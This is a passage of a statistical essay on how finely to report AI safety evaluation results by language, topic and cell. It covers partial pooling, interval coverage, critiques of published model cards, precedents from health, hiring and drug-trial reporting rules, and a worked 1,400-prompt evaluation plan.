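The examples so far assumed a known between-group variance, but evaluators can barely estimate it from seven languages. In the earlier test with 200 prompts per language, subtracting the noise leaves an S² of zero, so simple empirical Bayes gives every language the pooled rate of 3%.

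The James–Stein formula gives a different answer from the same data. It gives each language's own result a weight of 0.32, so the language with an observed rate of 5% gets an estimate of 3.6%. The two formulas differ only in whether they multiply V by G − 1 or G − 3. This matters more for seven languages, where the multiplier is 6 or 4, than for 112 cells, where it is 111 or 109. A true standard deviation of one point would also fit the data and would give the same language an estimate of 3.8%. Two evaluators could therefore both use partial pooling on this test and still disagree about whether there are any differences to report.

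Even when there is a real difference, the estimate of S² can be zero. This would happen in roughly three tests in ten in the example with six languages at 2.5% and one at 6%. The evaluators would then report the pooled rate for the 6% language, so results in practice would be less favorable than those in the table.

Using a single estimate of S² as if it were exact also makes the intervals too narrow. In one scenario of Kim's preliminary simulations, an empirical Bayes method's nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 26% of the time. Kim replaced it with a fully Bayesian version, which averages over many possible values of the between-group variance, weighted by how well they fit the data. This version never treats the groups as certain to be identical, so it doesn't pool them fully just because they happen to look alike in one sample.

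*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes HiBayES, a framework for evaluating language models that partially pools nested evaluation results by fitting a hierarchical model to them. HiBayES gives a full probability distribution for each quantity instead of a single number.

A Bayesian model also needs a prior, a distribution describing what seems plausible before the test. HiBayES uses priors that contain very little information, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues criticize it for giving users no way to include what they already know. The prior on the between-group variance hardly matters with hundreds of groups, but with seven it can largely determine how much the model pools.

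They propose using a whole set of priors and reporting the range of answers. Their model pools related subdomains, such as coding in Python and in C++, but treats broad domains such as law and coding as independent. Evaluators can apply the idea of a range to a safety test without the full method. For the subgroup with 5 failures in 50 prompts and a pooled rate of 3%, the estimate depends on the assumed spread:

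| Assumed between-group standard deviation | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 3.0% |
| 1 point | 4.0% |
| 2 points | 5.9% |
| 4 points | 8.1% |
| No limit (direct estimate) | 10.0% |

If earlier tests of similar models suggest a standard deviation between 1 and 4 points, the evaluators could report that the failure rate is probably between 4% and 8%, before allowing for the remaining noise. Readers can then see how much the estimate depends on the assumed standard deviation.

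### Intervals that are right only on average

A method's 95% intervals can contain 95% of the true rates over all groups but contain one particular group's true rate much less often. In the example with 5 failures in 50, the usual empirical Bayes interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 × √(S²V/(S² + V)), which runs from 2.8% to 8.9%. The Wilson interval from the subgroup's own data runs from 4.3% to 21.4%. The empirical Bayes interval is shorter, and more informative if the subgroup is typical of the others, but it doesn't include the subgroup's observed rate of 10%.

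If the true rates follow the assumed bell curve, about 95% of such intervals contain the true rate on average, but coverage varies by subgroup. It is above 95% for a typical subgroup, about 69% for one with a true rate of 7% (two standard deviations above the average), and about 23% for one with a true rate of 10%. Nearly all of the misses at these two higher rates make the model look safer than it is.

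Published tests often report only the average coverage across groups. The partially pooled intervals of Fogliato and colleagues were about 20% narrower than the direct ones. On most datasets they contained the true accuracy at least 90% of the time, but this was averaged over all topics, so the misses could have been concentrated in the topics where a model did worst. Herlihy and colleagues knew of no standard way to calculate intervals for James–Stein or empirical Bayes estimates in evaluations like theirs. The intervals from their own regression were up to 20% narrower than direct ones and had close to the stated coverage, but that coverage was also averaged over groups.

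Kim looked for groups in which partial pooling's intervals had poor coverage, and found some. Overall, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 86% of the time with 50 respondents and 82% with 800. More data narrowed the intervals but didn't remove the bias from an imperfect model. Kim also sorted the rates into quarters by how close they were to 0% or 100%. With 100 respondents, coverage was 68% in the most extreme quarter, compared with 92% to 96% in the two middle quarters. Kim couldn't establish the cause, but part of the shortfall may come from how the survey weights its respondents. In a safety evaluation with failure rates of a few percent, nearly all groups would have rates this close to 0%.

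## What current safety reports and reporting rules do

Developers that publish safety reports must decide how finely to divide the results. Anthropic's reports from 2026 give a single rate for some tests and a rate per topic for others, and one report has a full table by language. Health statisticians, schools, employers and drug regulators have faced the same choice for longer, and some have written rules for groups that are too small.

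### One rate for 16 topics and seven languages

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 covers 16 policy areas in seven languages with one harmless response rate, 94.67% (± 0.73 points). It has no rates by language. Other tests in the same card go into more detail:

| Test | Results reported for | Margins | Number of test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests | All topics and languages together | Yes | Not stated |
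| Child safety, self-harm, disordered eating (single requests) | Each topic, all languages together | Yes | Not stated |
| Elections (single requests) | The topic as a whole | Yes | 300 harmful, 300 benign |
| Extended conversations | Each risk area | Yes, in the tables | Stated for influence operations (160) |
| Bias Benchmark for Question Answering | All attributes together | No | Not stated |

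The single-request rates published for four individual topics are all above the overall rate of 94.67%. The model gave harmless responses 99.90% of the time on child safety, 99.67% on elections, 99.30% on self-harm and 95.69% on disordered eating. Illegal substances, which accounts for most of the decline since Opus 5, has no published rate.

If illegal substances account for at least half of the 1.67-point overall gap to Opus 5, and the 16 topics have equal weight, the failure rate on that topic must have risen by at least about 13 points. A topic with a failure rate of at least 13%, against 5.33% overall, has a break-even sample size of 18 prompts or fewer. The test was almost certainly large enough to reach that. If the margins are at the usual 95% level, ± 0.73 points implies about 3,600 independent responses, or about 230 per topic.

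Splitting the same 3,600 responses by topic and language would leave only about 32 for each combination, so the rate for each would be much noisier. Anthropic doesn't say whether this is why it reports one rate.

A full grid of results would be even less practical for the political test, because its 1,350 pairs of prompts include only one for each combination of 150 topics and nine kinds of task. Anthropic reports a single score for even-handedness, which rose from 94.9% for Mythos 5 to 98.3%, and explains in the text that the improvement came from two kinds of task: humorous stories that argue a position, and requests to persuade the user.

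Pooling is a particular problem for the bias benchmark because its bias score can be positive or negative. Mythos 5.1 scored −0.91% on questions with enough information to answer, so its errors leaned slightly away from stereotypes. In this score, a lean toward stereotypes about age would cancel out an equal lean away from stereotypes about race.

Some of the margins also have the flaw described earlier for rare failures. The range for the elections result, 99.67% (± 0.66), includes impossible rates above 100%, and scores of exactly 100% have no margin. With 300 prompts, 99.67% is one failure, so it is very little evidence that Mythos 5.1 is worse than the models that scored 100%.

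### The language table of April 2026

In April, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview listed harmless response rates by language for that model and two earlier ones. The table omits margins of error, but the card gives them for the overall rates. If the seven languages had equal numbers of independent responses, each language's margin would be about 2.6 times (√7) as wide as the overall one. Under that assumption, readers can estimate the noise and subtract it from the observed spread across languages.

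| Model | Failure rate in English | Average of the other six languages | Spread without noise (points) | Break-even prompts per language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 2.4% | 2.1% | 0.12 | about 16,000 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2.0% | 1.4% | 0.47 | about 650 |
| Opus 4.6 | 1.6% | 0.6% | 0.43 | about 380 |

Anthropic describes the differences between languages for Mythos Preview as "minimal", and noise alone could explain them. The margins of error imply about 8,000 independent responses per language. Even with that many, the best guess is that a single pooled rate is slightly more accurate for a typical language than that language's own rate.

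A pooled rate would hide that Opus 4.6 failed almost three times as often in English as in the other languages. The gap is about one percentage point, well above the margin of about 0.3 points on the English rate. The overall failure rate of 0.73% is less than half the English rate. English was also the least safe language for Sonnet 4.6 and for the Grok models described earlier.

So results from one developer's models on the same test can justify different reporting choices. An evaluator would drop the language table based on Mythos Preview's results alone, but keep it based on Opus 4.6's.

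The same card has no table by topic. It reports only, in a sentence below the language table, that Mythos Preview failed on more than 25% of requests about illegal substances, compared with less than 5% for Opus 4.6. A failure rate above 25% on this topic is compatible with the overall rate of 2.16% only if fewer than about 9% of the prompts were about it. The gap is so large that four prompts would be enough to make the topic's own rate a better estimate than the overall rate. Topic mattered most for the new model and language mattered least, but the April card has a detailed table only for language.

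Anthropic gives reasons for some of its categories. It added illegal substances "to drive and measure improvements in model performance over time". It merged its tests on child grooming and sexualization into one to match a change in its internal policy, and split disordered eating from self-harm. None of these reasons concerns sample size. The card for Fable 5.1, five months later, has no language table and no explanation for its absence.

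Cost or time may limit the number of languages tested more than concerns about precision do. Anthropic's 2025 card for Opus 4.1 reports results only in English and describes the evaluation as "abridged". The harder version of the test in the Mythos Preview card is also only in English. It has 1,000 prompts per category, down from 5,000, but the card reports only the overall failure rate, which is 0.86%. At that rate, 1,000 prompts would give each category a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, so small samples can't explain why the card doesn't break the results down by category.

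### Extended conversations, one risk area at a time

Anthropic reports each risk area separately for extended conversations because each has its own grading rubric. Its card for Opus 4.6 adds that the test cases may also differ in difficulty. Fable 5.1 responded appropriately in 84% of the child safety conversations and 60% of those about self-harm, but this doesn't show that it is safer on the first topic. An average of the two rates would be hard to interpret for the same reasons, even with more data.

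Readers can still compare two models within an area, and the changes often go in opposite directions in different areas. According to Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5, the model did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations. These changes would partly cancel out in a single pooled rate.

The samples behind such comparisons are small. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran 98 test cases in ten risk areas, with ten conversations per case, or about 98 conversations per area. It found no statistically significant difference from Opus 4.5 in any area. But with 98 conversations per model in each area and appropriate responses about 90% of the time, the two models' rates would have to differ by about eight points to be significant. The threshold is probably higher, because conversations from the same test case tend to turn out alike.

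The influence operations test in the Fable 5.1 card has the same structure, with 16 scenarios and ten conversations for each. If results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.25, the 160 conversations carry about as much information as 49 independent ones. Because the card states the number of scenarios and the number of conversations for each, readers can make this correction with their own guess at the correlation, which they could not do from the total alone.

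Changes to the tests make comparisons over time even harder. On self-harm conversations, Mythos Preview scored 94% (± 7) in the April card, and Mythos 5 scored 54% (± 14) in the September card. Noise can't explain a 40-point drop, but a stricter grader could. Anthropic had already replaced its self-harm grader with two new ones for the April card, and it warns in both cards that test updates affect the results. No model appears in both tables, so readers can't separate a change in the test from a change in the models.

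Anthropic published another card in November, for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, says Anthropic should clarify "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold" in the card's biological risk tests. The same criticism applies to safety rates, because without a threshold readers can't tell whether a margin of 14 points is too wide for the decision.

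### Google and OpenAI

Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, compares the model with Gemini 3.0 Pro on automated safety tests. It gives each result only as a difference in percentage points, without either model's absolute score. The difference for text is +0.10, with the note "non-egregious", and a single figure covers all the other languages tested.

If a hospital in Nairobi knows only the difference between two models' failure rates, it can't work out how often either model fails in Kiswahili, or even how often it fails overall. It is also hard to judge whether a difference of 0.1 percentage points is real. If the failure rate were about 2%, that difference would be statistically significant only with about 150,000 independent prompts per model, or somewhat fewer if both models answered the same prompts.

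OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, along with a shorter overview that compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the overview, OpenAI says Astra is "significantly safer" in higher-risk scenarios and applies age-appropriate limits "more consistently" for users under 18. These statements separate the results by type of situation and by user age, which few other reports do, but they don't give the size of the improvements.

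Six days after publishing the full card, OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The caution appears in the section on alignment, which reports tests of whether the model behaves as intended. Likewise, finding no failures on a few prompts does not establish that the model is reliable for a subgroup.

### When official rules withhold or merge a small group

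None of these cards states a minimum sample size for reporting a subgroup. Other fields have rules for this, which differ in when they apply and what they then require. The US National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) has standards for publishing percentages from its surveys, and New York City regulates bias audits of hiring software. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) writes guidelines for drug trials that regulators in many countries follow. The Every Student Succeeds Act, a US law on school accountability, covers results for groups of pupils.

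| Rule | Trigger | Consequence | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCHS | Fewer than 30 people, or too wide an interval | Withhold the percentage | Precision |
| New York City | Less than 2% of the data | The auditor may leave the group out of the main comparison | Not stated in the rule |
| ICH | A region too small for a reliable estimate | Merge similar regions, or borrow data from them | Precision |
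| School accountability | Fewer pupils than the state's minimum | Leave the group out of the school's rating | Precision and privacy |

The NCHS rule is the most exact. Under its *Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (2017), analysts first check that the group has at least 30 people. In surveys that sample people in clusters, the effective sample size (the number of independent responses that would be equally informative) must also be at least 30. Analysts then calculate a 95% exact confidence interval. They can publish the percentage if the interval is at most 5 percentage points wide, and they withhold it if the interval is 30 points wide or more. For widths in between, they publish only if the width is no more than 130% of the percentage.

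Applied to safety tests, the standard would have these effects:

| Failures | Exact interval | Publish the failure rate? | Publish the harmless rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 12 | 0.2% to 38% | No | No |
| 3 of 100 | 0.6% to 8.5% | No | Yes, with a footnote |
| 10 of 100 | 4.9% to 17.6% | Yes | Yes |
| 42 of 1,400 | 2.2% to 4.0% | Yes | Yes |

The second row shows that passing the test can depend on which percentage a developer reports. An interval 7.9 points wide is more than twice as large as a failure rate of 3%, but small relative to a harmless rate of 97%. In such cases, NCHS requires a footnote warning that the opposite percentage may be unreliable. Anthropic's cards report harmless rates, so they would usually pass the test even with samples too small to estimate failure rates well. A developer would need about 230 prompts to publish a failure rate of 3% under the test.

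Under the requirement for the effective sample size, a safety test like the earlier one with 100 math problems from ten templates would fall below the minimum of 30, because those problems are worth about 13 independent ones.

### A minimum share instead of a minimum count

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias. The auditor calculates the share of applicants the tool selects for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of these, then divides each share by the highest category's share to get an impact ratio. Under the city's 2023 rules, the auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The published summary must then include the reason for the exclusion, the number of applicants in the category, and the share of them the tool selected.

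Leaving out very small categories keeps them from distorting the results for the others. Suppose the tool selects 40% of applicants in every large category but, by chance, five of the seven applicants in a small one. The large categories are then compared with the small category's 71% rate, and their impact ratios fall to 0.56.

But a category's share of the data is a poor measure of how precise its results are. In an audit of 300 people, a category of seven is above 2%, so the auditor has to include it. In an audit of 100,000, the auditor may exclude a category of 1,900 people, even though its selection rate would have a margin of error of only about two percentage points. In the earlier grid of 112 equal safety cells, each cell has about 0.9% of the prompts, so an auditor could exclude all of them however large the test was.

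The rule's disclosure requirement is the part that would transfer best to safety reports. The city requires small categories to remain visible in the summary, whereas merging them into "other" would hide them. Readers still see each category's count and rate, and can judge for themselves how little evidence they provide.

### Merging regions in drug trials

Drug regulators generally want to see subgroup results even when the groups are small. The US Food and Drug Administration's 1998 requirement to report by age, race and gender sets no minimum size. The European Medicines Agency's guideline on subgroups in confirmatory trials, adopted in 2019, mostly covers how to interpret such results. Under it, regulators consider whether a difference between groups is biologically plausible and has appeared in other trials, and they don't treat a lack of statistical significance as proof that the groups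 respond alike.

The ICH guideline on trials in several regions, E17 (2017), comes closest to addressing the choice between pooled and separate estimates. Companies can plan to combine regions, or groups of patients across regions, if they have reason to think these are similar in ways that affect the disease or the drug. For example, they might combine countries with similar diets and medical practice. If a region is too small to give a reliable estimate on its own, the guideline suggests merging it with similar regions or using a statistical model to borrow information from them, which is partial pooling.

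Companies have to justify merging subgroups before they see the results. A developer following this approach would use earlier tests to decide which languages to combine. If it decided after seeing the results, it could easily merge a language with a bad result into a larger group, where few readers would notice it.

### Small groups of people and privacy

Under the Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015, US states rate schools on the results of subgroups, such as pupils with disabilities or those still learning English. Each state sets the minimum number of pupils a subgroup must have for its results to count. The number must be statistically sound, the same for every subgroup, and large enough that the results don't reveal personal information about any pupil. Most states have chosen a number between 10 and 30.

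Results for groups at these minimums are still very noisy. If half the pupils in a group pass a test, the margin of error is about 31 percentage points with ten pupils and 18 with 30. A higher minimum, however, excludes more pupils from the ratings. A school with 25 English learners is held accountable for their results in a state with a minimum of 20, but not in one with a minimum of 30.

Protecting privacy requires different precautions from ensuring precision. If a school reports that none of its eight pupils with disabilities passed, the figure is exact, and everyone who knows one of those pupils learns that pupil's result. Withholding that figure may not be enough. If the school publishes the total and the results of all the other pupils, readers can work out the missing result by subtraction, so the school has to withhold a second number.

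In most safety tests, privacy is no reason to withhold results for a small subgroup, because evaluators write the prompts. A failure rate from 12 invented questions in Korean reveals nothing about any Korean speaker. Privacy becomes a concern when the data come from real conversations or when evaluators break results down by groups of graders. Suppose 20 people grade a response and eight call it unsafe. If the evaluators also report that seven of the 19 graders under 65 did so, anyone who can identify the one older grader can work out that this person called it unsafe too.

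The relevant count in such cases is the number of people, not the number of prompts or ratings. Two graders over 65 who each rate 500 responses produce 1,000 ratings, which could give a fairly precise average of those two people's views. But each grader could subtract their own ratings from the group's results and learn exactly how the other rated. Collecting more ratings from the same two people would not prevent this, so the evaluators would need to recruit more older graders or merge the two into a wider age group.

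## Choosing how finely to report

Evaluators can settle most questions about granularity before they run a single prompt. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Name the decision that the report will inform.
2. Fix the groups in advance, according to where harm is plausible.
3. Set the highest failure rate that must not go unnoticed in any group.
4. Calculate how many prompts it takes to notice that rate.
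5. Divide the prompts among the groups.
6. Merge groups that are still too small, by meaning and not by result.
7. Test again wherever a result looks bad.

### The decision and the groups

NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, advises evaluators to start with the purpose of an evaluation, because it affects both which benchmark they choose and how they report the scores. The guide is mostly about tests of ability, but this step is just as important for safety tests. People making a release decision may need only an overall rate, while a safety team needs rates by topic and the hospital in Nairobi needs one for Kiswahili. Evaluators need to know which of these readers they are writing for to judge whether a margin of five points is good enough.

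The decision should also determine the groups. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), which is about using AI-generated samples in place of human participants, recommends defining subgroups before validation, based on the decision context rather than the data. Groups found in the results are less trustworthy because, as Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues write in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026), small groups are "both hard to estimate and easy to discover by chance".

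Evaluators can write down why the model might do more harm in each group, for example because a content filter works only in English. Barocas and colleagues note that well-known evaluations often focus on already disadvantaged groups, because poor performance for these groups may compound existing injustices.

Barocas and colleagues also distinguish confirmatory evaluations, which should give conclusive evidence about differences between groups, from exploratory ones, which can only suggest what to test next. A confirmatory evaluation works best with a few groups and needs enough data for each, in roughly equal amounts. One safety test can include both. The comparison across the seven languages could be confirmatory and the comparison across the 112 combinations of language and policy area exploratory, as long as they are labeled that way in the report.

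### The failure rate that must not go unnoticed

Evaluators can't tell from the break-even sample size whether the test could miss a serious problem, so they also have to choose the lowest failure rate that the test must detect. This is a judgment about harm, since a 5% failure rate might be tolerable for a while on questions about copyright, but not on questions about nerve agents.

The table shows how many prompts a group needs for a 95% chance of noticing a given failure rate. One rule flags a group after one failure, and the other after two. The false alarm rate is the chance of flagging a group that fails only 1% of the time.

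| Rate that must not go unnoticed | Prompts, one failure | False alarms | Prompts, two failures | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 13% | 22 | 2% |
| 10% | 29 | 25% | 46 | 8% |
| 5% | 59 | 45% | 93 | 24% |
| 2% | 149 | 78% | 236 | 68% |

Waiting for a second failure takes about 60% more prompts than stopping at the first, but it prevents most false alarms when the chosen failure rate is far above the ordinary one. Neither rule is much use for telling a 2% failure rate from a 1% rate.

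Dividing the total number of prompts by the number each group needs gives the most groups the test can support. If evaluators need to catch a 5% failure rate and wait for two failures, 1,400 prompts are enough for 15 groups. That covers the seven languages but is one group short of the 16 policy areas. Reporting all 112 combinations of language and policy area would take more than 10,000 prompts.

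These numbers assume unrelated prompts. For prompts that share templates, Qiu recommends estimating how similar the variants are from earlier results or from a pilot with at least 15 sources. Adding templates helps more than adding variants. In Qiu's math test, doubling the variants of each of 20 templates from five to ten would reduce the score's standard deviation by only about 2%.

They also assume correct grading. A grader that flags 5% of safe responses would produce almost five false failures in 93 prompts, on average, and trigger either rule nearly every time. Real failures are rare, so people can usually read every flagged response before counting it as a failure. Finding failures the grader missed requires people to label a random sample of responses, as discussed earlier.

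### Dividing the prompts

Suppose one of the seven languages accounts for 64% of use and the other six for 6% each, and the model fails 2% of the time in each language. The evaluators can divide their 1,400 prompts equally among the languages, divide them in proportion to usage, or divide half equally and half in proportion to usage.

| Allocation | Prompts in the main language | Prompts in each other language | Standard error of the usage-weighted rate (points) | Upper bound for a small language with no failures |
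|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 200 | 200 | 0.65 | 1.5% |
| By usage | 896 | 84 | 0.37 | 3.5% |
| Half and half | 548 | 142 | 0.42 | 2.1% |

The mixed allocation is a good default. It gives each small language 70% more prompts than allocation by usage does, and the overall rate is almost as precise.

Drug companies face the same choice when they run a trial in several regions. According to ICH's guideline *General principles for planning and design of multi-regional clinical trials*, equal allocation is best for detecting differences between regions but can slow recruitment, while proportional allocation can leave some regions with too few patients or none. ICH recommends a balance. Evaluators write their own prompts, so recruitment limits them less, although they may struggle to find translators and reviewers.

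Allocating samples by usage also means assuming that problems are most common in the groups with the most users. In the satisfaction ratings that Kawano and colleagues analyzed, the groups with the least data had the lowest satisfaction, so sampling in proportion to traffic gave the fewest ratings to the groups that most needed checking.

Evaluators can also use more prompts in groups whose results vary more. Neyman allocation makes the estimate of the overall rate as precise as possible by giving each group prompts in proportion to its weight times the standard deviation of its results. If people use all seven languages equally, and the model fails 15% of the time in one and 1% of the time in the others, the first gets about 524 of the 1,400 prompts and each of the others gets about 146. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) found that an approximate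 version estimated overall scores better than equal or proportional allocation at nearly all budgets.

Nobody knows the standard deviations before the test. *Position* (2025), which applies the formula to repeated runs of single questions, proposes estimating them from a small first round and then using the formula for the remaining budget. But when failures are rare, the first round may find none in an unsafe language, as happened 27% of the time in the earlier example with eight prompts. The estimated standard deviation for that language is then zero, and the formula gives it no more prompts. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) notes that *TS-Neyman* (2026) found that such rules can fail severely when they rely on a sparse pilot round. *TS-Neyman* uses a range of plausible values for each group's variation instead of a single estimate.

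Even with the right standard deviations, the formula only improves the estimate of the overall rate. *TS-Neyman* warns that it can leave few samples for groups with low variance or low weight, even when those groups matter for safety. It recommends setting a minimum for each group and publishing how many samples each received. ICH advises against a fixed minimum without a scientific justification, but a minimum based on the number of prompts needed to notice the chosen failure rate has one. Evaluators can give every group that many prompts first, then distribute the rest by usage or suspicion.

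### Merging groups and testing again

If the budget can't cover the minimum for every group, evaluators have to merge some. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) sorts a model's outputs into bands by confidence and merges neighboring bands, based only on their size, until each has at least 25 outputs. Languages and topics have no natural order as confidence does, so evaluators need another reason to treat two groups as neighbors. They could merge policy areas under the same heading, dialects of one language, or languages that share a content filter.

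Merging cells by result is a serious mistake. In the earlier grid, the model fails 5% of the time in all 112 cells, but about 60 cells show no failures by chance. An evaluator who merged those cells under "no problems found" would have 720 prompts without a failure, which by the rule of three seems to limit the failure rate to 0.4%, about a twelfth of the true rate.

Merging subgroups that are related in meaning can also mislead. *Reliable event rates for disease mapping* (2023) warns that combining neighboring areas with very different rates can misrepresent each of them. Listing the original counts under the merged rate lets readers check whether the subgroups differed this much.

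Evaluators should also keep some of the budget for a second round and decide beforehand what will trigger it. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026), which checks algorithms against patients' medical charts, uses a pilot sample to see whether allocating the remaining checks by risk would improve precision. It pools strata that have too little data to guide this choice. A safety test also needs a fallback, such as spreading the remaining prompts evenly across groups if none looks suspicious.

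The second round should normally use new prompts. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) instead repeats some of the first-round prompts, because a model can answer a prompt safely once and fail the next time. It uses the first results to rank which prompts to repeat. This is a good way to find failures that developers can fix, but the share of failures among prompts chosen this way isn't the group's failure rate.

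### Four ways to show a thin cell

Some cells will stay small whatever the evaluators do. Suppose the model fails on 2 of 12 Hindi prompts about self-harm and on none of 13 Hindi prompts about disordered eating, and its overall failure rate is 2%. The evaluators could report any of the following for the self-harm cell. The partially pooled estimate assumes that the cells' true failure rates have a standard deviation of two percentage points.

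| Option | What readers see | Whom it serves best |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress | An asterisk | Readers of large tables without intervals |
| Merge | Self-harm and disordered eating: 2 of 25 (2% to 25%) | Readers whose decision covers both topics |
| Raw count and interval | 2 of 12 (5% to 45%) | Safety teams and other evaluators |
| Partially pooled estimate beside the raw count | 2 of 12; best guess 4.9% | Readers who need one number for this cell |

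The best case for suppressing an unreliable percentage is that printing "16.7%" without a standard error or interval is worse than printing nothing. Parker, Talih and Malec (2017), who wrote the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) standards described earlier, explain that many of the agency's reports have no room for standard errors or intervals, so it needs an automatic rule for which percentages to print. In *Health, United States*, NCHS replaces unreliable percentages with an asterisk. Suppression also protects privacy when the data come from a few real people.

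Even this agency has a person review a figure before withholding it when nobody or everybody in a group has the condition, because such results can be important. Parker and colleagues also allow short reports to print an unreliable percentage if the analysts justify it and add a footnote. Safety reports usually have room for intervals, and replacing 2 of 12 with an asterisk would hide two harmful answers about self-harm. The case for suppression is therefore weak for evaluations with invented prompts.

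The Arkansas Department of Health's *Small Numbers Standards* (2025) recommends suppressing less, adding confidence intervals, and marking any estimate whose standard error is more than 25% of the estimate. For rare failures, that means marking every rate based on fewer than about 16 failures, however many prompts there were. A very safe model would have a mark on almost every rate, so the interval is more useful.

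Merging groups works best when their failures probably have the same cause and readers would act on them together. Parker and colleagues note that merged groups can suit a report better even when each group would meet the minimum standard alone. For the Hindi prompts, merging helps only readers who are responsible for both topics. A team that works on self-harm would see a merged rate half as high as the rate for self-harm alone.

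A raw count with an interval assumes nothing about other groups, and other evaluators can add their own results to it. But people look at the rate before the interval. If the table ranks cells by observed rate, the smallest cells cluster at the top and bottom, like the small schools in the earlier example. Evaluators can avoid this by listing cells in a fixed order and writing "2 of 12" without adding "16.7%".

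A partially pooled estimate helps someone who has to act on a single number, and its interval can be much narrower than a direct estimate's. In the quarter of groups with the least data, Kawano and colleagues' direct intervals averaged 15 points on a 100-point scale, while their best partially pooled ones averaged 7. But the pooled estimate depends on the assumed standard deviation. For the Hindi cell, it would be 2.8% if that were one point and 9.3% if it were four. ICH recommends planning checks of such assumptions in advance. A reader who saw the 4.9% figure without the raw count would not know that one in six answers was harmful.

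For most safety reports, the best default is the raw count for each subgroup with an interval. Evaluators can add a partially pooled estimate if they have good evidence about how much results vary across subgroups, and they can merge subgroups if they planned to in advance.

### A plan for 1,400 prompts

A developer wants to release a model in seven languages that people use about equally, and must first find out whether any language needs more work. Earlier models failed about 2% of the time. The developer decides that the evaluation must detect a 6% failure rate in any language. It divides 1,400 prompts equally across the seven languages and 16 policy areas, and keeps another 300 for a second round.

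The upper bounds in the table come from the rule of three, which applies when the model never fails in the test. They are therefore the lowest bounds the test could establish at each level.

| Level | Prompts in each group | Upper bound after no failures | What to print |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 1,400 | 0.2% | Rate and interval, with the language weights |
| Language | 200 | 1.5% | Count, rate and interval for all seven |
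| Policy area | 87 or 88 | 3.4% | Count, rate and interval for all 16 |
| Language and policy area | 12 or 13 | 24% | Counts only, in an appendix |

The overall bound holds only if the 1,400 prompts are unrelated. If the developer translated the same 200 prompts into every language, the overall bound could be as weak as the 1.5% bound for a single language.

The language rates belong in the main table because they answer the developer's question. A language with seven or more failures in 200 prompts goes to the second round. This rule has a 96% chance of flagging a language whose true failure rate is 6%, and an 11% chance of flagging one whose true rate is 2%.

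The developer also reports a failure rate for each policy area, because 87 prompts are enough to find large problems. If five failures in an area trigger a closer look, the developer would catch an area with a 10% failure rate about 94% of the time. If every area had a 2% failure rate, at most about half of such tests would produce at least one false alarm.

The report gives no failure rates for individual cells, since even a cell with no failures is consistent with a true failure rate of 24%. It still publishes the counts, so that readers can spot clusters of failures and combine the counts with later tests. The developer investigates any cell with three or more failures, the same threshold as in the earlier grid. The report should say that a cell without failures is not evidence of safety.

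All rates should be reported as failure rates, not harmless rates. Barocas and colleagues cite a warning from the US standards agency NIST that readers barely notice differences between numbers close to 100%. A drop in the harmless rate from 99% to 98% doubles the rate of harmful answers but looks trivial.

Suppose the developer finds 28 failures in the first round, nine of them in Hindi. It then uses all 300 remaining prompts on Hindi, with the same mix of policy areas as before, and finds 15 more failures. The table gives 95% Wilson intervals.

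| Language | Failures in the first round | Rate after the first round | Rate after the second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 2 of 200 | 1.0% (0.3% to 3.6%) | Unchanged |
| Arabic, English, Mandarin, Russian | 3 of 200 each | 1.5% (0.5% to 4.3%) | Unchanged |
| Korean | 5 of 200 | 2.5% (1.1% to 5.7%) | Unchanged |
| Hindi | 9 of 200 | 4.5% (2.4% to 8.3%) | 5.0% (3.1% to 8.1%), from 15 of 300 |
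| All | 28 of 1,400 | 2.0% (1.4% to 2.9%) | Unchanged |

Hindi's rate and interval hardly change, but the evidence of a problem in Hindi is now much stronger. If the true rate were 2% in all seven languages, about 13% of first rounds would have a language with nine or more failures, but the chance of 15 or more failures in 300 new Hindi prompts would be about 0.1%. If the second round had found only six failures, the new Hindi rate would have been 2.0% (0.9% to 4.3%), and the developer would have avoided retraining the model to fix a problem that probably didn't exist.

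The new Hindi rate uses only the second round. Hindi was tested again because its first-round result was high, so including that result would bias the rate upward. A language with a true rate of 2% that reaches seven failures by luck will average 3.9% in the first round, and 2.7% if the developer combines both rounds. *A Unified Adaptive Enrichment Design for Power Enhancement* (2026) describes a clinical trial method that shifts enrollment between subgroups after a first stage and uses both stages in its final estimate, but it estimates an average effect over all patients. The first-round count should stay in the table so that readers can see what prompted the second round.

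The overall rate should stay at 28 of 1,400. Adding the new prompts would give 43 of 1,700, or 2.5%, but only because Hindi now makes up 29% of the prompts instead of 14%. Putting the new Hindi rate into an equally weighted average would be better, but the average would come out too low because the developer replaces results only when they are high. If every language had a true rate of 2%, an overall rate calculated this way would average about 1.8%. The policy area rates should also use only the first-round results, for the same reasons.

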